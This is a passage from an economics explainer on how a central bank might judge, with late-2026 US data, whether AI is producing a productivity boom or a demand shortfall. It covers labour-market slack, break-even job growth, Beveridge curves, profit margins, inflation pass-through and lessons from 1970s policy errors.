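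Economists can't observe the premiums either, so they have to estimate them. Christensen and Rudebusch used four models designed to remove the premiums, but the resulting estimates of r* still differ by about a percentage point. The estimates are more consistent on the direction of change, so they are more useful for detecting a shift in r* than for determining its level.

Public debt seems to affect yields more than r*. The projected ratio of US federal debt to GDP rose by about 20 percentage points between 2020 and 2025. Around the budget events, the ordinary 10-year yield rose by about 3 basis points for each percentage point increase in the projected ratio, while estimates of r* rose by only 0.3 to 1.5 basis points. A central bank that overlooked this could attribute a rise in yields to optimism about AI when heavier government borrowing had caused it.

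Borrowing for AI investment can raise yields even if the investment never pays off. Barr cites an estimate that this investment will require $1 trillion of new debt over five years. While firms are building, their demand for funds raises the neutral rate, and the extra bonds may raise premiums too. If the building stops, the neutral rate falls back. Staff can check for a temporary rise by comparing real rates for the next few years with those further ahead. A building rush should mainly raise rates for the next few years, while an expected permanent rise in growth should raise both.

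A rise in real rates many years ahead, with premiums removed, is some evidence against a lasting demand shortfall, because investors who expected a shortfall would also expect the central bank to keep rates low. The rise is much weaker evidence that displaced workers are finding other jobs, because heavy investment can raise the neutral rate while they are still out of work.

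## Judge whether the labour market has slack

Bond yields can't show whether displaced workers are finding jobs, so a central bank also has to study the labour market. The latest US figures are hard to interpret. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when forecasters had expected them to add about 90,000, yet unemployment fell from 4.1 to 4.0 percent. Some economists thought the country had run out of workers, while others thought firms had stopped hiring.

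### When higher unemployment isn't slack

In *Opening Remarks for the “AI and Productivity across the Economy” Panel*, given in February, Fed governor Lisa Cook (2026) argued that even a rise in unemployment might not be a reason to cut interest rates. She suggested that AI could eliminate jobs before it creates new ones. Unemployment would then rise and some people would stop looking for work, even though productivity and output were growing strongly. In a boom like that, Cook said, higher unemployment "may not indicate increased slack", and the Fed might be unable to reduce it without adding to inflation. Education and training policies could target the problem better than monetary policy could.

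Suppose AI takes over the work of an insurance office and its clerks lose their jobs, while a care home can't find enough nurses. A rate cut leads people to spend more on insurance and care. The office handles the extra claims without rehiring anyone. The care home can't use the clerks as nurses, so it offers its nurses more pay and raises its fees, and the clerks stay unemployed.

If the care home also needs receptionists, the same rate cut gets some of the clerks back to work. Cook's argument therefore depends on what displaced workers can do and what people buy with the extra money. Strong output growth doesn't rule out a benefit from lower rates, because output also grew in the bakery town while the bakers were short of hours, and lower rates would have helped them.

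A rate cut can restore jobs and raise prices at the same time, as in the two-sector model by Brault and colleagues. Barr pointed out that some parts of the labour market may change permanently while others don't, and that policymakers may struggle to tell which are which in real time.

Some evidence supports Cook's worry about skills. *Workforce in motion*, a McKinsey report (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), estimates that about 11 million Americans in declining occupations may need to change jobs over the next decade, and that only about one in seven could do so with little or no retraining. Roughly 85 percent of growing jobs require some kind of credential. But this is a projection, and employers who can't find staff have more reason to train people or drop a requirement. Strong demand can therefore reduce mismatch as well as slack.

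When Cook spoke, unemployment was 4.3 percent. Employers wanted fewer coders, and unemployment among recent graduates had risen, but layoffs were low. Unemployment has fallen since then, so the Fed hasn't yet had to make the choice Cook described.

### How many new jobs are enough?

*Break-even job growth* is the number of jobs employers have to add each month to keep the unemployment rate steady. It depends on the growth of the labour force, which consists of everyone who is working or looking for work:

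break-even job growth = growth in the labour force × (1 − unemployment rate)

If unemployment is 4 percent and the labour force grows by 100,000 a month, employers have to add 96,000 jobs a month to keep the unemployment rate from rising. If the labour force shrinks by 50,000 a month, they can cut 48,000 jobs a month without raising the rate.

Break-even job growth has fallen a long way in the United States. In *Break-even employment declines as unauthorized immigration outflows continue*, Cheremukhin, Wilson and Zhou combined immigration court records with population and labour force trends. They estimate that break-even growth peaked at about 250,000 jobs a month in 2023, fell to about 10,000 by July 2025 and averaged −3,000 for the rest of that year. The main cause was unauthorized immigration, which surged from 2021 to 2024 and then reversed. In 2025, about 548,000 more unauthorized immigrants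 left than arrived.

A low break-even number can also hide slack, because the estimate follows the actual trend in participation, the share of the adult population in the labour force. If displaced workers gave up looking for jobs, participation would fall, and so would the number of jobs the country seemed to need. A drop in participation of 0.1 percentage points over a year removes about 276,000 people from the US labour force and lowers the break-even number by about 22,000 a month.

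Cheremukhin and colleagues therefore also calculated what the number would have been if participation had stayed constant. That gives about 30,000 a month for the end of 2025. A central bank that suspects displaced workers are giving up looking for work should compare job growth with this higher figure.

US employers added an average of 67,000 jobs a month over the previous year, according to ABC News' *What does the weak jobs report mean for interest rates?* (2026). That is above both benchmarks, so slack was probably shrinking. But the benchmarks are a year old, and the comparison doesn't show how much slack remains.

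Immigration estimates for 2026 are also very uncertain. The American Enterprise Institute's *Macroeconomic Implications of Immigration Flows, 2025–2028* (2026) projects that between 340,000 and 890,000 more people will leave the country than enter it that year. The two figures differ by about 46,000 people a month, though not all of them would have worked.

People who leave the country stop spending there, while workers displaced by AI stay but spend less. *U.S. population could shrink this year for the first time* (Brown, 2026) reports that the economists who made the population projection expect lower immigration to have little effect on inflation, because it removes both workers and customers. Lower immigration can therefore explain weak hiring without either slack or overheating.

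### What happened in November

The US unemployment rate fell from 4.14 percent in October to 4.03 percent in November because fewer people were looking for jobs. The number of people in work hardly changed. The labour force shrank by about 178,000 in November, according to *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026). In October, 7.07 million of the 170.68 million people in the labour force were unemployed. Subtracting 178,000 from both figures gives a rate of 4.04 percent, almost exactly the published rate for November.

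These changes are too small to mean much on their own. The jobs figure comes from a survey of employers, and the unemployment rate from a smaller survey of households. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), a monthly change in employment has to be about 122,000 in the employer survey, or 650,000 in the household survey, to be statistically significant. Even the gap of 96,000 between the forecast and the published jobs figure is below the threshold for the employer survey. This year's monthly figures range from a loss of 156,000 jobs in February to a gain of 214,000 in March, according to a chart in Brown's *U.S. economy surprisingly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026).

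Berger (2026), in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*, explains why Rainey's report that the labour force shrank by a million over the past year is misleading. The Bureau of Labor Statistics adopts new population estimates every January without revising earlier months, so the comparison mixes two sets of estimates. In an experimental series that corrects for this, the labour force grew by 337,000. That is slow growth, and it implies that about 27,000 new jobs a month were enough to keep unemployment steady.

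Economists explained the November figures in several of the ways a central bank has to consider. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics gave the shrinking-labour-force explanation. He called the report "awesomely strong" because employers can't add many jobs when almost everybody who wants one already has one. Andrew Husby of BNP Paribas said the economy was getting used to slow job growth and faster productivity growth, which is closer to the productivity-boom explanation.

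Heather Long of Navy Federal Credit Union was more worried. Few industries were hiring, and hourly pay had risen only 3 percent over the year while prices had risen 3.7 percent. Leisure and hospitality lost 31,000 jobs, as one might expect if households were cutting back on restaurants and hotels. If demand is weak, some of the people who left the labour force in November may have given up looking for work.

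Job growth differed across industries, which could be a sign of mismatch. Manufacturers added 13,000 jobs, helped by AI investment, and builders added 8,000, while Brown notes that financial firms cut jobs. But large-scale mismatch and a demand shortfall should both raise unemployment, unless many people stop looking for work.

Central banks can check whether people are giving up looking for work by tracking the share of 25-to-54-year-olds who have a job. This share falls when people give up, but retirement hardly affects it. Berger reports that it was unchanged in November at 80.7 percent. The number of people who had stopped looking because they thought no jobs were available was also about the same in October as in August, at roughly 450,000.

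Slow pay growth is the strongest evidence for slack in the November report. Long notes that pay growth over the year was the slowest in more than five years, when it should be accelerating if employers were competing for scarce workers. But Berger calculates that pay grew at an annual rate of 3.65 percent over the latest three months. On balance, the report fits a slow-growing labour force better than a serious shortfall in demand, but it doesn't show whether AI contributed to the weak hiring.

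### Vacancies against unemployment

Vacancies help to distinguish slack from mismatch. The *Beveridge curve* plots the vacancy rate against the unemployment rate. When demand weakens, vacancies normally fall and unemployment rises, and the reverse happens when demand strengthens, so the economy moves along the curve. If workers no longer fit the open jobs, vacancies take longer to fill and the curve shifts outwards.

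The reason is that hiring depends on how many people are looking, how many jobs are open and how well they match. A simple version is:

hires = matching efficiency × √(unemployed people × vacancies)

Take a town with a labour force of 1,000, where 16 people lose or leave their jobs each month. Unemployment stays steady only if employers also hire 16 people a month. With a matching efficiency of 0.4, 40 unemployed people and 40 vacancies produce 16 hires a month. The table shows three other ways the town could reach 16 hires.

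| Situation | Unemployed | Vacancies | Matching efficiency | Hires per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 40 | 40 | 0.40 | 16 |
| Demand shortfall | 64 | 25 | 0.40 | 16 |
| Mismatch | 64 | 40 | 0.32 | 16 |
| Scarce workers | 32 | 50 | 0.40 | 16 |

The same number of people are out of work in the second and third rows. Vacancies have fallen to 25 in the demand shortfall, while in the mismatch case 40 jobs are still open and the unemployed can't fill them. More spending would create more vacancies in both cases, but in the mismatch case it would mostly add to the jobs that employers already struggle to fill.

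AI could make the curve harder to read. Suppose software companies stop advertising for junior programmers because AI does the work. Total vacancies fall, which looks like weak demand. But if households and firms still spend as much as the economy can produce, vacancies should open up elsewhere, such as in care homes or on building sites. A central bank therefore needs data on vacancies by industry and occupation as well as the total.

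The curve can also move for reasons unrelated to skills. After a recession, firms can advertise jobs quickly but take months to fill them, so vacancies and unemployment are both high for a while. Employers may also advertise jobs they are in no hurry to fill. Several months of high vacancies, unlike a single month, are good evidence that demand isn't the main problem.

### Which signs arrive first

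The table lists other signs in roughly the order in which US data become available. The last column gives the main reason each sign could mislead.

| Sign | Slack | Mismatch | When available | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours and unwanted part-time work | Hours fall, part-time work rises | Little change outside affected jobs | Within weeks | Noisy from month to month |
| Where jobs are disappearing | Losses spread to shops and restaurants | Losses stay in exposed occupations | Within weeks for industries, later for occupations | Other shocks can hit the same industries |
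| Vacancies and unemployment | Few vacancies | Many vacancies | One to two months | The curve can move for other reasons |
| Quits | Fall almost everywhere | Stay high where workers are scarce | One to two months | People who fear AI may also stay put |
| Time out of work | More people unemployed for short and long periods | Long-term unemployment stays high as other unemployment falls | Six months or more | The long-term share can rise when the job market improves |
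| Pay after losing a job | Recovers as demand recovers | Stays much lower | A year or more | Too late for most rate decisions |

Hours worked are the quickest sign of slack because a firm with too few customers can shorten shifts before it lays anyone off. The average private-sector workweek was 34.4 hours in October, up from 34.2 a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. That adds as much labour as a 0.6 percent rise in employment, so it is evidence against a broad shortfall in demand.

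Unwanted part-time work, by contrast, suggested some slack. The number of people working part time because business was slow rose by 356,000 in October to 3.25 million. If that continued for several months and the workweek also got shorter, a central bank would have good reason to suspect weak demand. Those changes would be an early warning even if employment still looked normal, as it did in Reyes's study of AI uncertainty.

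Data on quits arrive a little later but show how workers see their own prospects, because people rarely leave a job if they doubt they will find another. The household survey gives a rough early indication by counting unemployed people who quit their last job. Their number fell from 914,000 in August to 766,000 in October. That could mean workers are less confident, but this count is much less reliable than a survey of quits because it misses people who go straight to another job, as most who quit do.

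A rise in the share of unemployed people who have been looking for work for a long time doesn't always mean that there are more of them. In November, 28 percent of unemployed Americans had been looking for at least 27 weeks, the highest share since 2021. But Berger found that the number unemployed for 15 weeks or more had hardly changed over the year, while the number unemployed for shorter periods had fallen, which raised the long-term share.

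Berger takes this as a sign of improvement, and it counts against a worsening demand shortfall, in which both numbers should rise. But mismatch would look roughly the same, with employers hiring the people who are easiest to place while the rest wait. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *26.0 percent of the unemployed had been out of work 27 weeks* (2026) also shows that the long-term share rose from 21.5 percent in July 2024 to 26 percent in December 2025, before most of this year's fall in unemployment. The arithmetic of the past year can't explain that earlier rise. A central bank would learn more by following the same people over time to see whether those out of work for half a year are former clerks and programmers.

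The best test of mismatch is to compare the pay of displaced workers in their new jobs with the pay of colleagues who kept theirs. If AI has made the clerks' experience worthless, they will earn much less even when unemployment is low, while the colleagues who supervise the AI may get a raise. If the clerks lost their jobs only because demand fell, their pay should recover when demand does. But this comparison has to wait until displaced workers find new jobs, and the main US survey of them takes place only every two years.

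Hours and vacancies are probably the most useful combination for a quick diagnosis. A fall in both across many industries points to slack. If hours hold steady and vacancies stay high while unemployment rises, mismatch is more likely. Neither measure is reliable alone, but random errors in the two surveys are unlikely to coincide for several months.

### Has AI reduced hiring?

The signs in the table show whether the labour market has slack, but not whether AI caused it. Economists have looked for AI's effect by comparing workers whose jobs AI can do with workers whose jobs it can't.

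The best-known study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, used records from the payroll company ADP to follow employment by age and occupation. In the first version, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 13 percent relative to less exposed occupations. Employment of experienced workers in the same occupations hadn't fallen in the same way. There was less sign of an effect on pay, so a central bank that waited for wages to fall might miss the drop in employment.

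A relative fall of 13 percent in exposed occupations can come mostly from growth in other occupations. If employment drops from 100 to 94 in exposed occupations and grows from 100 to 108 in the others, the relative fall is 13 percent, but only 6 percent of the exposed jobs have disappeared. In that case, many of the young people who would have become programmers may be working in other jobs.

The study controls for anything that affects a whole firm, such as higher borrowing costs or a loss of customers. This helps because technology companies hired heavily when interest rates were low and cut back when rates rose. But it can't fully rule out those causes. Even without AI, a firm that had hired too many programmers might stop recruiting junior ones first, and the effect would be largest among young people in jobs exposed to AI.

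Other research supports the finding for young workers but suggests that the overall effect is small. Barr cites work by Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger that reached a similar conclusion from résumés and job advertisements. He also cites a paper by Menaka Hampole and co-authors, in which AI replaced labour in some tasks but had little effect on total employment, because workers moved to other tasks and firms hired elsewhere. In a New York Fed survey, some firms that used AI were reducing their hiring plans, but many more planned to retrain staff. All of this research dates from 2025, and AI has become much more capable since.

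In November 2026, researchers at the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US estimated that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if white-collar employment had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that there are about 31.9 million such jobs, compared with 33.4 million on the earlier trend. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers say the gap comes from firms hiring fewer people rather than laying workers off.

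The estimate of 1.5 million missing jobs depends heavily on whether white-collar employment would have kept growing at its old trend rate after 2019. If annual growth would have been 0.3 percentage points lower anyway, for example because fewer people were joining the labour force, the estimate falls by almost half. Lower immigration could have caused part of such a slowdown.

The researchers also mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as possible causes. Over-hiring could explain why white-collar employment fell after April 2023, but a firm that had only hired too early should return to its old employment path, not end up 4 or 5 percent below it. High interest rates are a better explanation for the rest of the gap. If they are the cause, lower rates would bring back some of the jobs, and the missing jobs would be a sign of slack after all.

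Entry-level job advertisements offer some evidence that AI is involved. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of all advertisements was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021–2026 average in industries that use AI widely, while it hardly changed in the economy as a whole. But the average includes the hiring boom, and the industries that use AI most, such as technology and finance, are also sensitive to interest rates.

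The weakness in white-collar work shows little sign of having spread to the rest of the economy, as it would in a broad demand shortfall. Employment outside white-collar work has grown by 4.4 million jobs, though that total may make demand look stronger than it is. Health care added an average of 31,000 jobs a month in the year before October, when all employers together added only 48,000. People need hospitals even when they are cutting back, so growth in health care can hide weakness in businesses that depend on household spending.

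White-collar work may also have begun to recover. Employment in professional and business services rose by 269,000 between October 2025 and October 2026, which doesn't fit a simple story of AI replacing more office workers every month. But the sector includes cleaners and security guards as well as lawyers and consultants, so firms could be hiring more cleaners while employing fewer junior analysts.

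Some of the people who would have held the 1.5 million missing jobs work in other occupations, and some may never have come to the United States, so fewer than 1.5 million of them are idle. In October, unemployment among people aged 25 and over with a university degree was only 2.6 percent, so a large group of unemployed professionals is unlikely. That rate excludes new graduates under 25, for whom the evidence of an AI effect is strongest. If they are waiting for a first office job, lower interest rates might help them find one. But if they have taken work in shops and restaurants, they no longer count as unemployed, and a central bank could easily overlook them.

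## Read prices, incomes and spending together

A productivity boom and a demand shortfall can both cause low inflation, so to tell which is happening, a central bank also has to look at what people earn and what they buy.

### Two economies with the same growth and inflation

Suppose output grows by 2.5 percent and prices rise by 2 percent in each of two economies. The table shows invented figures for both, adjusted for inflation.

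| | Last year, both | Economy A now | Economy B now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | 55 | 56 | 53.5 |
| Profits and other income | 45 | 46.5 | 49 |
| Total income | 100 | 102.5 | 102.5 |
| Consumption | 68 | 70 | 68 |
| AI investment | 4 | 4.5 | 9 |
| Other investment | 14 | 15 | 13.5 |
| Government purchases | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| Exports minus imports | −3 | −4 | −5 |
| Total output | 100 | 102.5 | 102.5 |

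Economy A looks like a productivity boom that is reaching households. Wages and consumption are rising, and firms are investing in more than AI. In Economy B, wages have fallen, consumption is flat and investment outside AI is shrinking. Income has moved from workers to owners, as it does when AI displaces workers, and a surge in data centre construction has made up for the lost demand.

Unit labour costs alone would be misleading. They rise by 1.3 percent in A and fall by about 3 percent in B, so staff who took a fall as the sign of a boom would pick B.

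B may not need lower interest rates yet. If everyone who wants to work has a job, AI investment is providing enough demand for now. But if that investment fell back to 4 and imports fell by 2 as a result, output would drop to 99.5, about 3 percent below what the economy can produce. The central bank would then have to cut rates by 1.5 points to close the gap, if each percentage-point cut adds 2 to spending as in the earlier displacement example. If people in B are looking for work and can't find it, the economy can produce more than 102.5 and demand is already too low.

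### What each reading should look like

| Reading | Productivity boom | Demand shortfall from displacement | When US data arrive | Main distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit labour costs | Fall because each hour produces more | Fall partly because pay slows | About five weeks after the quarter | Large revisions |
| Profit margins | Rise until competition lowers prices | Rise if wages fall faster than sales, then shrink if sales keep falling | About two months after the quarter | A few very profitable companies |
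| Breadth of price changes | Prices slow mainly where firms use AI | Prices slow for most things households buy | About a month | Energy and tariffs affect many prices at once |
| Labour share | Steady, or falls while wages catch up | Falls and stays low | About two months after the quarter | It was falling long before AI |
| Consumption by income group | Grows in most groups | Falls among workers, may grow among shareholders | Weeks for card data, often a year for surveys | Card data leave out many households |
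| Saving rate | Falls if people spend gains early | Rises if workers are afraid | About a month | One-off payments and taxes |
| Loan arrears | Steady or falling | Rise among people who have lost pay | A month or more after the quarter | Changes in who can get a loan |
| Investment outside AI | Rises | Weak | About a month after the quarter | No official category for AI |

### Costs and profit margins

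US unit labour costs fell at an annual rate of 0.7 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). Prices rose anyway, so something other than labour costs must have pushed them up.

A rough calculation shows by how much. In the third quarter, GDP grew at a rate of 6.2 percent in dollars and 4.3 percent after inflation, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). The prices of what Americans produce therefore rose at a rate of about 1.8 percent. If labour costs make up 53 percent of the price of a typical product and fell by 0.7 percent, the rest of the price (profits, rent, interest, taxes and the wearing out of equipment) rose by about 4.6 percent. The result is approximate because the figures cover slightly different parts of the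 economy and the labour-cost figure predates an upward revision to GDP.

Profits are a large part of the explanation. The Bureau of Economic Analysis reports that they rose by $206 billion in the third quarter, after rising by $384 billion in the second. In August, Warsh said that profits at S&P 500 companies had grown by more than 20 percent over the past year and that margins were high by historical standards.

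This counts against a broad demand shortfall today, because firms that are short of customers usually have to accept lower margins. It also suggests that firms are keeping much of the gain from cheaper production. If competition later forces them to pass it on, inflation could fall without demand weakening.

High profits can also make AI look more disinflationary than it is. Lenzu points out that most studies of AI at individual firms measure productivity by revenue. A shop that uses AI to find customers willing to pay 5 percent more will seem 5 percent more productive if its rivals' prices stay the same, even though its costs have not fallen. Early evidence suggests that firms use AI more in marketing and customer support than in production, so this mistake could be common.

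Estimates of quarterly labour costs, like those of productivity, can change a lot after they are first published. Trading Economics' *US Labor Costs Fall Unexpectedly in Q3* shows that the estimated rise for the last quarter of 2025 went from 2.8 to 4.4 percent within weeks. In September the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) put growth in labour costs over the year to the second quarter at 1.4 percent. Hourly pay fell by 0.1 percent after inflation over the same period, so weak pay partly explains the slow growth in labour costs.

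### How many prices are rising

U.S. consumer prices rose 3.8 percent in the year to October, and core inflation reached a three-year high of 3.3 percent, according to Xinhua's *U.S. core PCE inflation hits 3-year high in October* (2026). These figures come from the PCE price index, which the Fed uses for its 2 percent target.

Inflation is 3.8 percent if a tenth of what people buy gets 20 percent more expensive and all other prices rise by 2 percent, but also if every price rises by 3.8 percent. The first case looks like a problem in one market, while the second suggests that spending is too strong or that some cost has risen for everyone.

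The US is closer to the second case. Warsh found that 54 percent of the 199 components of the PCE index had risen in price by more than 3 percent over the previous year. That share peaked at about 77 percent after the pandemic and was 32 percent in the two decades before the pandemic. If AI were already making a wide range of products cheaper, or if most households were cutting back, the share would probably be lower.

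Price rises across many goods and services don't prove that demand is too strong, because expensive fuel raises the cost of delivering almost everything. But ABC News' *Fed minutes* (2026) reports that in October a "vast majority" of Fed officials worried that inflation could persist even if petrol prices kept falling and the effects of tariffs and AI construction faded.

The choice of months matters too. Prices rose at an annual rate of 2.1 percent between the second and third quarters, but they rose by 0.5 percent in September and 0.3 percent in October, an annual rate of almost 5 percent. People could therefore choose a period that supports either the expectation that AI will lower inflation or the case for higher interest rates.

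### Chips and electricity

AI is also raising some prices directly. Liberty Street Economics' *AI's Macroeconomic Challenges and Promises* (2026) says that rising memory-chip prices are now raising the prices of consumer electronics. It also cites a report that AI is affecting energy prices.

These increases can look like a supply problem even though strong demand caused them. If data centres buy up memory chips, phones cost more and people buy fewer of them. Shapiro's method would classify that as supply-driven inflation because it covers the market for phones, not the market for chips.

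Higher electricity bills can reduce spending in a way that looks like AI displacing workers. A family whose power bill rises by $20 may spend $20 less at restaurants. Restaurants then lose sales, as they would if AI had taken people's jobs, but the family's pay hasn't fallen. Staff can distinguish the two cases by checking whether household income has fallen or only the amount left after bills.

### How AI could change the link between costs and prices

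Even if staff knew exactly how much AI had changed firms' costs, they might not know what that would do to inflation. A simplified version of Lenzu's model is:

inflation = pass-through × (cost pressure − productivity) + expected inflation

Each term in brackets is a variable's deviation from the value it would have if prices and wages adjusted immediately. Cost pressure rises when output is above potential, when inputs such as chips are scarce, or when firms find it harder to borrow or hire. AI might reduce that pressure by helping firms schedule production and manage inventories, but it could also add to the pressure by making many firms depend on the same chips and specialists.

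*Pass-through* is how much of a change in costs ends up in prices this quarter:

pass-through = (1 − θ) × (1 − βθ) / θ × (1 − Ω) × Θ

Here *θ* is the share of firms that leave their prices unchanged in a quarter, and *β*, which is close to 1, is how much firms care about next quarter compared with this one. *Ω* measures how closely firms follow their rivals' prices. *Θ* is at most 1 and is lower when firms' costs tend to rise and fall together.

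Suppose *β* and *Θ* are 1, *Ω* is zero, and three-quarters of firms leave their prices unchanged each quarter. Pass-through is then about 0.08. If AI pricing software leads half of firms to change their prices each quarter, pass-through rises to 0.5, six times as much. But the same software may also make it easier for firms to copy rivals' prices. If *Ω* rises to 0.5 as a result, pass-through falls to 0.25.

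This makes inflation harder to use as evidence. If expected inflation is unchanged, a fall in inflation of half a percentage point could mean that costs are 1 percent lower with a pass-through of 0.5, or 6 percent lower with a pass-through of 0.08. Lenzu concludes that AI's overall effect on pass-through is unclear and probably differs between industries. He recommends that central banks look more at firms' costs and pricing decisions, and rely less on the usual relationship between inflation and the output gap.

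Businesses may already have changed how they set prices. According to ABC News, Waller said in November that they seemed more willing to pass on their costs and thought customers could handle price increases of about 3 percent. He attributed this to psychology rather than AI.

### Who receives the income

The labour share of US business income fell to 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. But the decline began long before AI. A chart in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) shows that the share was 66.2 percent at the end of 1960 and has mostly been between 54 and 57 percent since 2010.

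Workers' share of income has also fallen on a broader measure. Pay and benefits made up 49.6 percent of all US income in the third quarter, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). This year could be the only one since 1929 in which they make up less than half.

The direct effect on demand is probably modest so far. The labour share is about 2.7 percentage points below the middle of its range since 2010. If the people who gained that income save 10 to 20 cents more of each dollar than those who lost it, the difference Mian and colleagues found between the top tenth and everyone else, spending is lower by 0.3 to 0.5 percent of business income. Strong investment can easily make up for that, at least for a while.

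Wages are a more immediate concern. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Cost Index* (2026) shows that private-sector wages rose 3.1 percent in the year to September but fell 0.6 percent after inflation. The index keeps the mix of jobs constant, so a shift toward low-paid work doesn't explain the fall.

Total hours have hardly grown either, so American workers as a group are earning about the same after inflation as a year ago. Yet Warsh reported in August that real consumption had risen by more than 2 percent over four quarters. Much of that increase must have come from other income, borrowing or people saving less. This fits McKay's estimate that shareholders are spending some of their gains from the AI boom.

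### Who does the spending

Consumer spending grew at an annual rate of 3.8 percent in the third quarter, according to a first estimate that the government later revised up (*US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, Rainey, 2026). Spending then stalled. After inflation, it rose by 0.1 percent in September and was almost unchanged in October, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Personal Income and Outlays, October 2026* (2026).

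Households saved 4.1 percent of their after-tax income in October, and the bureau's figures imply that they saved about 3.6 percent in September. The increase could mean that people are worried about their jobs. But Xinhua notes that October's income included one-time payments from a rebate on Medicare premiums, and people often take a while to spend a rebate. A central bank should wait for several more months of data before treating the increase as a sign of worry.

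Total consumption can also grow while most people cut back. Suppose the richest tenth of households do 40 percent of the spending and increase it by 6 percent, while everyone else spends 0.5 percent less. Total consumption grows by 2.1 percent, which looks healthy. But a fall in share prices could then do a lot of damage, because if the richest households cut their spending, the others would have no extra income to replace it.

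Loan arrears can help to reveal hardship among displaced workers, who may fall behind on car loans and credit cards while national totals still look good. If arrears rise along with the national saving rate, that is a strong hint that some people are running out of money while others save more. Arrears are a late sign, because people usually use up their savings first and lenders often wait at least 30 days before they count a payment as overdue. They can also rise because banks lent to riskier customers a year or two earlier, so staff should compare borrowers with similar credit records.

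### Investment with and without AI

In August, Warsh said that business investment in equipment and intangibles, such as software, had grown by about 9 percent over four quarters, and that AI was probably behind more than half of this year's growth. Investment has since grown faster. Rainey reports that business investment grew at an annual rate of 12.7 percent in the third quarter, the fastest since 2020. Spending on computers and related equipment rose 37.4 percent, and spending on software rose 9.6 percent.

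It is hard to tell how healthy investment outside AI is, because official statistics count computers and software but don't count AI separately. A new computer system for a hospital's billing office is counted in the same category as one for training AI models. Lenzu found that in the third quarter of 2025, the largest AI investors spent over 65 percent more than a year earlier, while other S&P 500 companies spent 9 percent more. The 9 percent increase is a good sign for other large companies, but the figure is a year old and leaves out small firms.

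Housing investment fell at a rate of 3.3 percent in the third quarter. Rainey says data centres squeezed out home building. If so, the fall reflects a shortage of workers and materials rather than weak demand. But mortgage rates above 7 percent have also reduced home sales, so weaker demand explains some of the fall.

Investment also overstates how much AI spending supports American jobs, because much of the equipment comes from abroad. Lenzu cites an estimate that about a third of global AI investment goes to data centres and two-thirds to computer equipment. If a company spends $90 billion in those proportions and imports all the equipment, investment rises by $90 billion but US output rises by only $30 billion. American firms make some of the equipment, so the actual increase in output is larger.

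This is one reason measures of demand differ. Purchases by US consumers and investment by US firms and home buyers grew at a combined rate of 5.8 percent in the third quarter, while GDP grew at 4.3 percent. The first figure shows how willing Americans are to spend, but it overstates the strain on American workers and factories. Because of imports, US output would also fall by less than investment if the building stopped.

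GDP estimates can change a lot after they are first published. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) put second-quarter growth at 1.5 percent, and the figure is now 2.2 percent. Revisions have already raised the third-quarter figure from 3.4 to 4.3 percent.

### The best explanation at the end of 2026

These readings fit an economy with too much demand better than one with too little. Consumption and investment grew fast in the third quarter, profits are high, and most prices are rising faster than they should. The closest match in the earlier table of six explanations is an expected gain that has not yet arrived, in which people and firms spend more before productivity rises. Output per hour is rising, so some of the gain has probably arrived, but not enough to bring inflation down.

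Tariffs and energy prices make this less certain. They have raised inflation, but nobody knows exactly by how much, so a central bank could overestimate how much of it comes from excess demand. It would be harder to argue that the US now has a large shortfall in demand, because tariffs and expensive fuel don't explain why real spending grew so fast.

Demand could still fall short later. The US has the growing consumption of Economy A, but also the falling labour share and AI investment rush of Economy B. Wages are not keeping up with prices, so spending depends heavily on investors and a few companies building data centres. Demand could weaken quickly if AI disappoints them, or later when construction slows.

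Forecasts for the end of the year show slower growth but no slump. In late November, the economist Menzie Chinn noted that GDP and private domestic demand were both on track to grow at a rate of 2.9 percent in the fourth quarter (Chinn (2026), in *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”*). The November figures for income and spending, due on 23 December, will show whether household spending picked up again after October.

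## Learn from earlier misreadings

The US economy of late 2026 may look quite different once the figures are revised. US policymakers have misjudged supply before, and economists can now compare what officials believed with what later data showed.

### The 1970s: slack that wasn't there

In 1970 the US government assumed that potential output was growing by 4.3 percent a year and that unemployment could fall to 4 percent without pushing inflation up. Both figures seemed reasonable, since output had grown by an average of 4.2 percent a year from 1950 to 1969 and most independent researchers agreed with the official estimates or went higher. But productivity growth had already begun to slow. The government lowered its figure for potential growth to 4 percent in 1974 and reached 3 percent only in 1979. Economists now think that unemployment in the early 1970s could have fallen only to about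 6 percent without pushing inflation up.

Orphanides (2000), in *Activist Stabilization Policy and Inflation*, calculated the interest rate the Taylor rule would have prescribed each quarter, using only the figures published at the time. The official output gap was too pessimistic by about 2 percentage points in 1969 and by more than 10 in 1975. That error alone would have made the rule's interest rate between 1 and 5 points too low. Besides the errors in estimating potential output, early data understated actual output, which may explain up to 5 points of the 1975 error.

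With the data available at the time, Taylor's rule gives rates close to the ones the Fed chose, so following it would have led to much the same mistakes. The Fed looks careless in hindsight because the rule gives much higher rates with today's data.

The record of the Fed's August 1970 meeting shows how this happened. Inflation was above 4 percent, and the committee that sets interest rates split six to six over whether to ease policy further. One governor argued for easing because output would still be 5.5 to 6 percent below potential by the middle of 1971, and the members who favored easing won. The forecast for output was good, but the estimate of potential was far too high.

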